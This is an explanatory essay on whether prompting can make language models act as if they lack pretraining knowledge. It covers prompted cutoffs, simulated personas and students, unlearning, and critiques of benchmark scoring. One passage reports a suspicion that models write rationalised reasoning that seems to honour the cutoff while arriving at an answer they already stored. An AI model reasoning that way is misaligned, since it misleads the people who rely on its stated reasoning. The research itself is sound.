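# Can a prompt make a language model act as if it lacks knowledge it absorbed in pretraining?

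## What acting ignorant would require

Large language models absorb a great deal about the world from their training text, but some uses call for answers that leave part of that knowledge out. A researcher may want a forecast made as if from an earlier year, a company may want survey answers from an imaginary customer who has never heard of its product, and a test designer may want the mistakes a ten-year-old would make. The easiest approach is to write the request into the prompt. People disagree about whether this works, and partly about what "works" should mean.

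Suppose a researcher types, "Today is 1 March 2019. Using only what people knew by this date, how likely is it that the Wimbledon tennis championships will take place in the summer of 2020?" The organisers cancelled that tournament because of COVID-19, and this fact appears many times in a current model's training data. A good response would give a probability of around 98% and an ordinary reason, such as that Wimbledon had run every year since 1946. An obviously bad response would give 3% because of the pandemic. A less obvious bad response would give 70% and explain that weather, strikes or an outbreak of disease can disrupt a big event. That explanation mentions nothing after March 2019, but hardly anyone at the time would have lowered the probability by nearly thirty points for such reasons, so the lower estimate probably comes from the model's knowledge of the cancellation.

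Leakage is any effect of supposedly unknown knowledge on a model's answer, whether or not the answer mentions it. The 70% response avoids all mention of the forbidden knowledge but still depends on it, which *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls surface compliance.

### Weights and prompts

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly those units affect one another. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The later stages, called post-training, include training by reward and turn the model into an assistant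 that follows instructions. Stored knowledge, which papers call "parametric knowledge", is whatever the trained model can produce from its weights without finding it in the prompt. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing.

A prompt is the text a model receives when someone uses it. A system prompt is the part that comes before the conversation and sets its terms, and it usually comes from whoever runs the service. Either can contain a persona, meaning a described person whose answers the model should produce, or a prompted cutoff, meaning an instruction to answer as if the model knew nothing from after a stated date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical wording: "Assume you are an AI with a knowledge cutoff of December 31, 2020." Such an instruction changes what the network computes when it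 answers, but leaves its weights unchanged.

### Three standards

The claim that a prompt made a model "forget" a fact could mean that the model does not state the fact (silence), that it answers as a model that never learned the fact would (equivalence), or that the fact is gone from the weights (removal). A prompt cannot achieve removal because it does not change the weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, also distinguishes removal from suppression. Suppression can act on the input, the network's internal states or the output, whereas true removal often requires modifying all the weights. Prompting acts on the input, so the question is whether it can achieve silence or equivalence.

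A model can deny knowing about something and still be influenced by what it knows. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used personas who, according to the prompt, had never heard of certain real but obscure items, such as psyllium husk. Two models were each asked 96 questions about whether the persona knew an item, and both answered no every time. In a separate experiment with the same kind of instruction, on five models, the personas still rated real items with favourable facts on record 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar-looking names ("Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk). Someone who had heard of neither should have had little reason to prefer the real one.

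Meeting the removal standard does not guarantee that a model meets the others. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer could train a new model without any copyrighted image of Spiderman and it could still produce something that resembles Spiderman, because models generalise from the remaining material. Similarly, a model with no record of a fact can sometimes work it out. The equivalence standard allows for this, since it requires only that the instructed model do so about as often as that model would.

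### Equivalence as a comparison of distributions

A model does not hold one fixed answer to each question. It assigns probabilities to many possible answers and usually draws one of them, so equivalence has to compare the whole spread. Let *q* be a question, *i* the instruction to act ignorant and *r* a possible response. Write P(*r* | *i*, *q*) for the probability that the model in hand gives *r* after the instruction and the question. Write Q(*r* | *q*) for the probability that an otherwise identical model, trained without the knowledge, gives *r* to the question alone. Equivalence then requires

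P(*r* | *i*, *q*) ≈ Q(*r* | *q*)

for every response, and for every question on which the knowledge has any bearing. The left side describes simulated ignorance: behaviour that comes from telling a model to act as if it did not know something it has learned. The right side describes true ignorance, the behaviour of a model that never learned the thing in question.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), a study of prompted cutoffs, includes an example in which the cutoff is 2018 and the model is asked in which year the Tokyo Olympics took place. The Games were postponed to 2021, but a model with no data past 2018 should give the scheduled year, 2020. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a model would answer 2020 in 98% of draws and 2021 in 2%, while the instructed model answers 2020 in 70% and 2021 in 30%. One common measure of the distance between two distributions is half the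 sum of the absolute differences, which here is ½ × (|0.70 − 0.98| + |0.30 − 0.02|) = 0.28. Perfect equivalence would give zero. A single draw of "2020" from the instructed model would not show whether the two models are equivalent, because 2020 is its usual answer even with the leak. The question depends on the COVID-19 postponement without mentioning it, so the definition has to cover more than questions that ask for the forbidden fact directly.

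The comparison comes from machine unlearning, a field that studies how to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the whole model. Much of the early motivation was legal and came from the European "right to be forgotten". In *In-Context Unlearning*, Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023) tried to do this through the prompt. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow dataset) to classify text, for instance film reviews as positive or negative. To "unlearn" one review, they put it at the start of the prompt with its label flipped, added two to six other reviews with correct labels, and then gave the text to classify. They wanted the results to be close to those of a model retrained without the review, and the two were hard to tell apart on their statistical test.

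This result may not generalize well to pretraining knowledge. The flipped label offset the influence of single examples from a fine-tuning set of 25,000, whereas a pandemic appears throughout pretraining data, in texts about tennis as well as medicine. Still, *In-Context Unlearning* led to the larger question examined in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, which is whether a prompt could make a model set aside everything after a given date.

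### The missing counterpart

Hardly anyone has Q. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a researcher would need a new training run for each date or fact under test. Retraining from scratch is called the "gold standard" in the unlearning literature, but Bogen and colleagues note that it is often too expensive for today's models. Some models have never seen later text, such as the twelve that Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained for *DatedGPT*, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. But these models have only 1.3 billion weights each and lack far more than the forbidden facts, so they cannot serve as the "otherwise identical" model for a large commercial system.

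Researchers therefore use stand-ins, each with a weakness. Li and colleagues test models on events from after their training cutoffs, where the ignorance is real, but questions about these events might be harder than questions about earlier ones. Lee and colleagues made up products and organisations, and *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) used a published set of fictitious authors, on the grounds that no model can have stored knowledge of people who never existed. But a model may treat a made-up name as less trustworthy than a real one, even if it has encountered neither. Pawelczyk and colleagues came closest to the real Q by fine-tuning several "shadow" models, some with the examples in question and some without, which is practical only because fine-tuning takes little compute.

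Researchers can also write by hand the answer an ignorant model should give, as with 2020 for Tokyo. Asai and colleagues do this by asking whether a named historical event ever occurred, where "no" is correct if the pretended date falls before the event. A model with no knowledge of the event might also answer "no" and pass for the wrong reason, so they keep only events that the model dates correctly without a cutoff instruction.

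### Scoring a forecast

Testing a forecaster on future events means waiting, sometimes for years, for the outcomes. Asking a model to pretend it is an earlier date avoids the wait, because the model can be tested on archived questions with known outcomes. The risk is that a model that has read the outcome will look like a skilled forecaster. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not: B = (*p* − *y*)². Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

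Li and colleagues report two forecasts that illustrate the scoring. Under a cutoff of 1 January 2023, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 1 January 2024. There was none, so the score is (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016, which is excellent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, gave a 67% chance that a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. None did, so the score is (0.67 − 0)² = 0.4489, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. The ceasefire question falls before the models' training cutoff and the Artemis question after it, so the difference is consistent with leakage but doesn't prove it. A lasting ceasefire within the year would have seemed unlikely even without hindsight, and only averages over many questions can distinguish hindsight from a sensible guess.

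In the Wimbledon example, the good response gets the worst Brier score, where lower is better. That response, 98%, scores (0.98 − 0)² = 0.9604, while the leaky 70% scores 0.49 and the response that openly cites the pandemic scores 0.0009. Under a prompted cutoff, a good Brier score can therefore be a sign that the model has failed to act ignorant. The score should instead be close to the one a truly ignorant forecaster would get.

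### Refusing, admitting and inventing

Refusing to answer a question is different from simulating ignorance. Nobody in March 2019 had a reason to decline a question about a tennis tournament, so an ignorant model wouldn't decline one either. Peleg and colleagues also stress that a model that declines to answer may still hold the knowledge in recoverable form.

"I don't know" is the right answer for an imaginary customer surveyed about an unfamiliar brand, but not for the Wimbledon question, because a forecaster who has never heard of COVID-19 still knows a good deal about Wimbledon. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, fine-tuned models to output the word "forgot" whenever a question involved something marked in the prompt. With "Paris" marked, the model answers "forgot" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. This is sensible for their purpose,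 keeping confidential material from outsiders, but it fails the standard of equivalence, because a model that had never learned where the tower is would guess or say that it didn't know, not that it had forgotten.

Takashiro and colleagues object that the flipped labels in *In-Context Unlearning* train a model towards wrong answers rather than making it forget. The objection has some merit. On a true-or-false quiz, a model that doesn't know the answers gets about half of them right. A model that gets every answer wrong has used the right answers to do it, and anyone could recover them by reversing its replies. But wrong answers don't rule out ignorance. When a user asks the 2024 model from Yan and colleagues about Claude Code, a programming tool from February 2025, it makes something up. Since a truly ignorant model can also be confidently wrong, only the frequency and pattern of its mistakes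 distinguish it from a model that is acting ignorant.

### Facts and skills

The discussion so far has concerned facts, but a model simulating a pupil has to withhold a procedure and use a believable wrong one instead. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) describes simulated children on whom teachers can practise, among them a third-grader working on subtraction with regrouping ("borrowing" from the next column). Each simulated child has a profile of what it knows and which misconceptions it should keep. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models struggle to "unknow" both facts and procedures, and that it can be hard to get them to attempt a problem by a wrong method that a real person would use.

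In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) asked six models to take a Norwegian reading test as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old would, and added that the pupil might not always be right. Real pupils in grades 4 to 6 averaged 68.7% correct, while the models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%. Every question came with its text, so the models didn't have to forget any facts, but they did have to read less well. To follow that instruction, a model has to read it with the same ability it is supposed to limit. Role-play in games can raise the same problem. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes a character who speaks no Spanish and must respond accordingly to a Spanish sentence, even though the model playing the character understands every word.

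Equivalence is also harder to define for a skill than for a date. A date at least determines which documents the ignorant model would never have seen. No such set of documents exists for reading comprehension or subtraction, which a model learns from patterns across nearly everything it reads, and Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data cannot target such patterns. Balog and Bakken therefore use children as the comparison. This changes the question somewhat, because a ten-year-old differs from a language model in many ways besides reading less well.

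## Three answers to the question

A prompt can often keep a model from revealing what it knows. When Lee and colleagues told personas that they had never heard of a real item, the personas never claimed to know it. Researchers disagree about whether a prompted model also behaves like one that never learned the information, and they give three main answers. On the selection view, a well-written prompt is often enough, because a model has learned to write as many different people and the prompt selects among them. On the surface view, a prompt changes what the model says, but the forbidden knowledge still shapes the answer. On the assistant-training view, the main obstacle is post-training, which replaces the many possible speakers with one well-informed character. These labels are only for convenience, and some researchers hold parts of more than one view.

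### Selecting an ignorant speaker

Everyone whose writing ended up in a pretraining collection lacked most of the knowledge in it. Sports reporters in 2018 had never heard of COVID-19, and few could have explained organic chemistry. A model predicts the next words of a 2018 article about Tokyo's Olympic stadium better if it infers from the text so far that the writer expects the Games in 2020. If it gave a high probability to "2021", training would correct it. On the selection view, then, the model has already learned to imitate ignorance, and the prompt only has to make clear who is speaking.

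Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tried this idea on a small scale, using an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. Type A authors believed one set of statements, type B authors believed a different set, and type O authors believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had one author, who wrote only what they believed. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them without author labels. Of the articles the network produced, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted a type B author, and 36% fitted only type O. A simple classifier could also identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an article, with 98% accuracy.

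The network had learned both sets of statements, yet nearly two-thirds of its articles kept to one set. The selection view depends on this ability to keep knowledge that is in the weights out of the text when the speaker lacks it. But the toy world is a favorable test, because about a third of the articles came from type A authors, which gave the network thousands of clean examples to imitate. There may be almost no such examples for simulating a customer who has never heard of a certain brand, since people seldom write about things they have never heard of.

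Andreas also gives an example from a real model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In the text, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat is a physicist, Pat predicts that both will fall at the same rate. When Pat has never seen the demonstration, Pat predicts that the ball will land first, and the text then says this is wrong and explains why. So the model can write a character who doesn't know the physics, but it still uses that knowledge in the narration.

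In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe the model behind a chatbot as a simulator that can play any number of characters. At the start of a conversation many characters fit the text, and each new line rules some of them out. They compare this with a game of twenty questions in which the user asks the model to think of an object. The model doesn't settle on one, so if the user has it generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies. They argue that a pretrained model likewise has no true voice of its own behind the characters. If they are right, when the model plays an ignorant character, no knowledgeable speaker behind that character has to hold anything back.

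In one of their examples, a chatbot names France as the world football champions, although Argentina won in 2022. They suggest thinking of the chatbot as playing a helpful person "from the standpoint of 2018". This resembles a prompted cutoff, but the chatbot had finished its training before Argentina won, so it actually lacked the knowledge. They also limit their account to pretrained models and call the effect of later fine-tuning unclear.

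People who write prompts professionally or for research have still adopted the idea. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) holds that all possible characters already exist in the model and that a role prompt makes it favour suitable ones. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in conversation with a parent. Older simulated children used more complex language and were better at recognising that another person can hold a false belief, much like real children. Milička and colleagues argue that the abilities people attribute to a model belong to the persona it is simulating. However, GPT-4 was sometimes more accurate than a child of the simulated age should be.

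Asai and colleagues apply similar reasoning to dates. They designed their prompts to control which parts of its existing knowledge the model selects, not to improve its reasoning. One prompt has the model restate its cutoff before it answers, so the text it continues includes its own statement of the cutoff as well as the outside instruction. This makes sense on the selection view, because a speaker who has just said they know nothing after 2018 will probably keep to that. However, Asai and colleagues report many cases in which the model still fails to suppress what it knows.

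Ordinary use provides another argument for the selection view. A model helping someone with a tax form makes no visible use of what it learned about medieval Iceland. Since any given prompt leaves nearly all of a model's knowledge unused, a better prompt could plausibly leave one more fact unused.

### What a prompt leaves in place

On the surface view, the problem with that argument is that medieval Iceland has nothing to do with tax forms, whereas forbidden knowledge is relevant almost by definition. There is little reason to tell a model to ignore the postponement of the Tokyo Games unless it bears on the question, and training has tied the words of such a question to the postponement. The instruction to ignore it is just more text. A model can follow that instruction by leaving out certain words, such as any mention of a pandemic. It is much less clear what following it would mean for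 a number, since nothing in the wording of "70%" shows that it is too low for Wimbledon.

Li and colleagues state most directly the view that prompts and similar measures change a model's output but not its stored knowledge. They suspect that some of the reasoning a model writes before answering is rationalisation, a plausible argument for an outcome it has already stored. They add that training by reward might encourage this, because it favours both reasoning that follows instructions and answers that turn out to be right. A model that has stored the outcome can satisfy both aims with an argument that respects the cutoff and still arrives at the stored answer.

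Simulated surveys depend on the assumption that each persona answers from its own knowledge. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers rarely state this assumption. But a single model generates all the personas' answers. Asking a persona what it knows doesn't test the assumption, because the same simulation produces that answer too.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, extend the argument from facts to skills. They describe a "competence paradox" in which developers train a model to be broadly capable and to correct its own mistakes, and users then ask it to behave like someone who understands only part of a subject. They argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert habits still shape its reasoning while it plays a beginner.

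They describe how a believable simulated beginner should behave. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger gets 26 for 52 − 38. A simulation of this pupil should make the same mistake on 71 − 46, giving 35, and keep making it when someone rewords the problem or continues the conversation. It should get 58 − 32 right, because the misconception makes no difference there, but without using an expert's shortcuts. A model that makes random errors in otherwise correct work may look like a weak pupil, but a trainee teacher couldn't use it to practise diagnosing a misconception.

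In this example the paradox seems milder than it sounds, because a model could apply the wrong method column by column without ever working out the right answer. A prompt that says only "a weak third-grader" is harder to follow, because the model then has to decide which mistakes such a pupil would make. Yuan and colleagues therefore want developers to specify what knowledge a simulated learner can use, where its errors come from and how it changes with teaching. Their theoretical paper gives reasons to expect that a model can't unknow a method, but they ran no experiments to test this.

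The surface view also needs more support than unchanged weights. Stored knowledge may not affect a particular answer, as the tax form shows, so anyone who claims that it does has to show this case by case. People would also fall short of the view's standard, because they have difficulty setting aside what they know when reasoning about someone who knows less, which psychologists call the "curse of knowledge". An economist writing a forecast as if it were 2007 would presumably have the same trouble.

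### One character in place of many

On the assistant-training view, the selection account is roughly right for pretrained models but not for the assistants developers make from them. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* argues this at length. Developers want an assistant to give similar replies to similar requests, in a consistent voice. A pretrained model is bad at this because its voice changes to fit whatever text comes before. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* compares such models to "exquisite corpse", a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a text or drawing after seeing only a fragment of what the others have done. Post-training removes most of this variation, and it would remove many of the ignorant speakers too if they were part of it.

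Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, describe assistant training as a change from a "mixture of voices" to a "single voice". In their account, it freezes the model's identity as a helpful agent and treats every user as a general user. It also weakens or eliminates negative human traits, which they call the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. Their examples of missing traits concern hardship and social difficulties more than ignorance, but ignorance could plausibly be lost in the same way, since a helpful assistant is a character who knows the answer.

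Moon and colleagues therefore simulate people by giving pretrained models a text to continue, with no instruction to pretend. Each text is an interview in which the simulated person tells a long life story. To set the date, the researchers add an exchange in which the interviewer asks what year it is, and they write the person's answer themselves, for instance "2007".

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* concedes that pretrained models, whose training text includes Wikipedia and books, also struggle to "unknow". They reproduce many typical human errors and wrong methods, but usually less often than people make them. If a model leaks knowledge before assistant training, that training can't be the whole obstacle, so this view becomes a claim about how much worse the training makes the problem.

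There is also some evidence that assistants can learn to respect the limits of a character's knowledge. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, five of six proprietary assistants rarely let a character use speech it could not hear or understand, and they still used what the character was allowed to know. The open-weight models mostly failed. However, the prompt contained both the hidden fact and a record of what the character could perceive. This makes it easier to identify what the character shouldn't know than when that knowledge has to be separated from everything else a model learned in pretraining.

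### A sum over possible authors

A formula from *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* helps to locate the disagreement. As before, let *i* be the instruction, *q* the question and *r* a possible response. Let *a* be a possible author, meaning someone with particular beliefs, aims and gaps in knowledge. In a slightly simplified form (the original uses an integral), the formula is

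P(*r* | *i*, *q*) = Σₐ P(*a* | *i*, *q*) × P(*r* | *a*, *i*, *q*)

To get the probability of a response, we multiply each possible author's probability given the prompt by the probability that this author would give the response, then add the products. Andreas's encyclopedia has three types of author, each with a probability of one-third before an article begins. If the article opens with a statement that only types A and O believe, the probability of type B falls to zero.

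Suppose a user types, "Pretend you know nothing after 2018. In which year will the Tokyo Olympics take place?" The answer might come from someone really writing in 2018, a later writer who follows the instruction, or a later writer who ignores it. The table gives invented numbers for these three writers. The first row shows how often each would answer "2021", and the other rows show how much weight each gets.

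| | Writer in 2018 | Later writer, pretending | Later writer, not pretending | Overall chance of "2021" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's chance of answering "2021" | 2% | 25% | 98% | |
| Weights after "Pretend you know nothing after 2018" | 10% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Weights after the opening of a news report dated May 2018 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Weights after the same news report, in an assistant | 15% | 75% | 10% | 29% |

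For the instruction, the sum is 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.30. A truly ignorant model would answer "2021" about 2% of the time, so the model still uses a good deal of hindsight. Two-thirds of the 30% comes from the writer who is pretending. The instruction's wording causes this, because hardly anyone in 2018 had a reason to write about knowing nothing after 2018, so the phrase is evidence that the author lives later. Even a weight of 10% for the genuine 2018 writer may be too high.

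The news report does much better because it looks like something a person in 2018 would write. On the selection view, prompts should therefore be more like that one. The last row shows the assistant-training view, on which the report barely changes the weights because post-training has already fixed the character.

The surface view concerns the first row. The same network computes all three authors' answers, so its knowledge of the postponement could affect even the answer it gives as the 2018 writer. If that writer's probability of answering "2021" rose from 2% to 15%, the news report would produce "2021" about 16% of the time, even with nearly all the weight on the right author.

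Some evidence fits the idea that prompts tend to make a model write as an informed author. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* compared models speaking as a character with models writing the character's line as the author of the scene, who knows everything in it. Models leaked knowledge the character lacked nearly as much in the author's role as in the character's. The paper's explanation is that fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what the characters failed to notice, so continuing a scene from full knowledge is the familiar task. The GPT-3 text about Pat follows the same pattern. The comparison doesn't prove that explanation, because models can leak at similar rates under two framings for different reasons.

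The formula is also limited because it describes human writing, which a model matches only in the ideal case of complete training on representative text. Real models sometimes mix statements from authors who could not be the same person. Andreas quotes a GPT-3 passage whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother's death, then recalls how she always made it.

The formula also doesn't describe what happens inside the network. Anyone can split a set of probabilities into a sum of this kind, whether or not the network contains anything that corresponds to separate authors, and Shanahan and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether it does. We therefore can't use the formula to determine whether the 2018 writer's figure is 2% or 15%.

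Training by reward also pushes a model towards responses that score well, whether or not any human author would have written them, so the assistant's row in the table is only a loose description.

Finally, a model trained only on text from before 2019 would be a mixture of everyone who wrote before then, including engineers, gamblers and Olympic officials. To make a model trained on later text equivalent to it, a prompt would have to exclude the later writers and keep all the earlier ones in the right proportions. Getting the model to imitate one suitably ignorant author would not be enough. For example, if the prompt imitates a news report, the model may get the year right but still answer too much like a journalist.

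### Where the views part

Researchers can test several of these disagreements. One is whether a model keeps to a pretended date when a question depends on a later event without naming it. If context selects an earlier author, such indirect questions should cause few extra failures, but on the surface view, prompts should fail most often on them. A related question is whether, and by how much, answers that mention nothing forbidden still lean towards what the model knows.

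A prompt may affect skills differently from facts. Milička and colleagues' results with simulated children suggest that a model can lower its apparent ability on request, but Yuan and colleagues expect expert habits to show through. The views also differ on whether an instruction stops the network from retrieving a stored fact or only keeps the fact out of the output.

The assistant-training view makes the most specific prediction, since many models exist in both a pretrained and an assistant version. Given the same natural context, the pretrained version should act more like a model that never had the knowledge. If both versions reveal the knowledge about equally, the cause is something they share. It also matters whether larger models and models that reason at length before answering do better or worse, because they are better at following an instruction to ignore something but also have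 more to ignore.

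## Whether a pretended date holds for direct and indirect questions

A direct question is about a fact that changed after the pretended date, such as who is president of the United States. An indirect question is about something that a later event changed, but it doesn't mention that event. An example is the year of the Tokyo Olympics. On the surface view, a prompted cutoff should fail most often on indirect questions. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tested both kinds and found a very large difference between them, but later work with the same questions found a much smaller one.

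### Three sets of questions

The study has 1,667 items. For 675 of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed facts that changed on a known date since 1960. One item asks whether TikTok is accessible in India, which banned the app in 2020. With a pretended cutoff in that year, the expected answer is yes.

Another 303 items are questions about the meaning of a word that is new or has changed its sense. With a pretended cutoff around 2010, the model should define "TikTok" as something like the ticking of a clock.

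The remaining 689 items are indirect. The researchers collected more than 200 Wikipedia articles on events since 2000 and had GPT-4o list other things each event had changed. COVID-19 led to the Tokyo item. The 2016 Brexit referendum led to a question about whether EU citizens could work freely in the UK in 2021, which someone with no knowledge of the referendum should answer with yes.

The researchers removed near-duplicates and any item that none of three other models answered as expected without a cutoff, then checked the rest by hand. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with two long cutoff instructions. Both gave the date on which the model's memory ends and told the model to assume it had never learned anything later and to answer without explanation. Average success was about 82.5% on direct facts, 70.0% on word meanings and 19.2% on the indirect items.

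On the Tokyo item, a model that picks 2021 without a cutoff succeeds if it switches to 2020 when the prompt sets a cutoff of 2018. On roughly four in five indirect items, the models failed by keeping their original answer.

### What a changed answer measures

According to the paper, the direct and indirect items each have two options, and any change of answer counts as a success. This works if the model first picks the later outcome, because the other option is then the expected answer. But an item stayed in the set if at least one of three models knew the later outcome. Suppose a model doesn't remember the postponement from 2020 to 2021 and picks 2020 without any instruction. Picking 2020 again under the cutoff would be correct but count as a failure, while switching to 2021 would count as a success.

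A similar problem affects an item that asks whether Greenland is part of the European Economic Community, with a cutoff of 1970. The answer key gives "yes" without the cutoff and "no" with it. Greenland joined with Denmark in 1973 but left in 1985, so a model that knew this history would answer "no" both times and fail the item.

With two options, a model that answered at random would change its answer half the time. The 19.2% on indirect items is far below that, so the models mostly kept giving the later outcome rather than guessing. Guessing could also account for part of the 82.5% on direct facts. If a model followed the instruction on a share *k* of the items and guessed on the rest, its success rate would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, and 82.5% would mean that *k* is only 65%.

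For word meanings, a separate program turns each definition into a list of numbers and measures how similar it is to the old and new meanings. The score is

share of old meaning = similarity to old ÷ (similarity to old + similarity to new)

and the item counts as a success if the cutoff instruction raises this share at all. A rise from 0.40 to 0.41 is enough, even if the definition still describes a video app. If the instruction only caused random rewording, the share would go up about half the time, so the 70.0% is best compared with a baseline that could be as high as 50%.

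### Restating the date and recalling dated facts

Asai and colleagues took one of the two instructions and had the model write a sentence stating its cutoff (self-recall), a sentence about relevant facts with their years (question-recall), or both before it answered. Self-recall followed by question-recall generally worked best.

One example asks whether El Salvador has adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, which it did in 2021. With a cutoff in that year, the model answered "yes" under the basic instruction. With both kinds of recall, it wrote that its knowledge stopped at the end of 2020 and that El Salvador had adopted the US dollar in 2001, then answered "no". Recall can also fail. When a model had to define "flash mob" without any knowledge from 2003 onwards, its recall sentence mentioned the first widely recognised flash mob, in 2003, and it then gave the modern definition.

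Asai and colleagues' own benchmark covers 900 wars, battles and other historical events, with 100 from each century from the 13th to the 21st. For each event, they asked whether it ever occurred, and they tested it at ten cutoff distances, from zero to nine years. The cutoff distance is the number of years from the cutoff year to the event, so for an event in 1789, the cutoff year runs from 1789 back to 1780. A cutoff year of 1789 means that the model's memory is supposed to end on 31 December 1788, so the right answer is "no" even at distance zero.

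With the basic instruction, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 72.0% accuracy, with 67.3% when the event was at distance zero from the cutoff and 74.9% at distance nine. With both kinds of recall, the average rose to 89.5%, and accuracy stayed between 88.9% and 91.0% at every distance. The basic instruction is evidently less effective for events close to the cutoff, and recall largely removes this weakness.

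However, the right answer is "no" at all ten distances, so a prompt that made the model always answer "no" would score 100%. Asai and colleagues report no results for cutoffs after the event, where the model should still say "yes". Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model saying "no" more often regardless of the cutoff. Every question also names its event, so the benchmark tests only direct questions.

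The evidence on indirect questions comes from the older set of causal items, for which Asai and colleagues added a strict score that counts only the expected answer as a success. Self-recall followed by question-recall raised this score from 50.5% to 66.4% for GPT-4o, from 39.0% to 58.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 61.6% to 70.2% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Better wording helped, but the models still failed on about 30% to 41% of the items.

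### Why the same questions gave different scores

The table shows GPT-4o's results in both studies. The first two columns use the same cutoff instruction.

| | Original study | Retest by Asai and colleagues | Retest with both kinds of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct facts | 85.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% |
| Word meanings | 74.6% | 66.8% | 71.1% |
| Indirect items, any changed answer | 14.4% | 56.7% | 74.0% |
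| Indirect items, expected answer only | | 50.5% | 66.4% |

In the original study, GPT-4o did 71 points worse on indirect items than on direct ones. In the retest, the difference was 8 points on the comparable measure.

Besides adding the strict score, Asai and colleagues kept only the indirect questions that all three of their models answered correctly without a cutoff. This removes cases where a model already answers 2020 without one. They also describe the items as having four options. The original paper reports two, although its prompt for generating the items specifies four. With four options, a model can switch from the later outcome without choosing the expected answer, which is why the strict score is lower than the score for any change.

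The filtering probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Suppose GPT-4o changed its answer on 56.7% of the items where it knew the later outcome and never changed it on the others. It would then have to know the outcome on only about a quarter of the original items to get 14.4% overall (0.144 ÷ 0.567 ≈ 0.25). That seems low for the consequences of major world events. Filtering also doesn't obviously explain the drop on direct facts. Neither study reports the results that would separate these causes, so the 19.2% average is weak evidence for how much harder indirect questions are.

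Indirect questions do seem harder, though. All three models in the retest scored 8 to 17 points lower on them than on direct facts, even when any changed answer counted as a success. That scoring favours the indirect questions because they have four options and the direct ones have two, so a model picking at random would avoid its original answer 75% of the time on indirect questions and 50% on direct ones.

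Some of the answer keys are also doubtful. One indirect item sets a cutoff of 2010 and asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. Equatorial Guinea hosted it, after Morocco lost the tournament over its request for a postponement because of Ebola. The expected answer is Morocco, but African football's governing body only chose Morocco in January 2011, so a model with no information from after 2010 would have no basis for that answer.

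Another item asks when the YouTube Partner Program launched, with a cutoff of 2005 and "never launched" as the expected answer. The question names something from after the cutoff, so it is really a direct question. Asai and colleagues use it to illustrate how recall improves answers on the indirect set, and some of the measured improvement may come from similar items.

### Counting leaks instead of changed answers

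In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the leakage rate, which is how often a model's response contains information from after the cutoff. They tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on four tasks. For the two tasks with a single answer, they included only items the model could answer correctly when no cutoff applied.

One of these tasks has 304 questions that ask for the exact date of an unpredictable event, such as the grounding of the cruise ship Costa Concordia. The pretended date is a week, a month or a year before the event, so the correct answer is "I don't know." When GPT-4o was only told to assume an earlier date, it gave the real date of the event in 67.3% of cases at a week before, 34.0% at a month and 12.1% at a year. Adding a sentence that ruled out later information reduced these rates to 38.0%, 9.5% and 3.5%. The same sentence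 had little effect on Gemini, which still gave the real date in 97.7%, 94.4% and 71.7% of cases.

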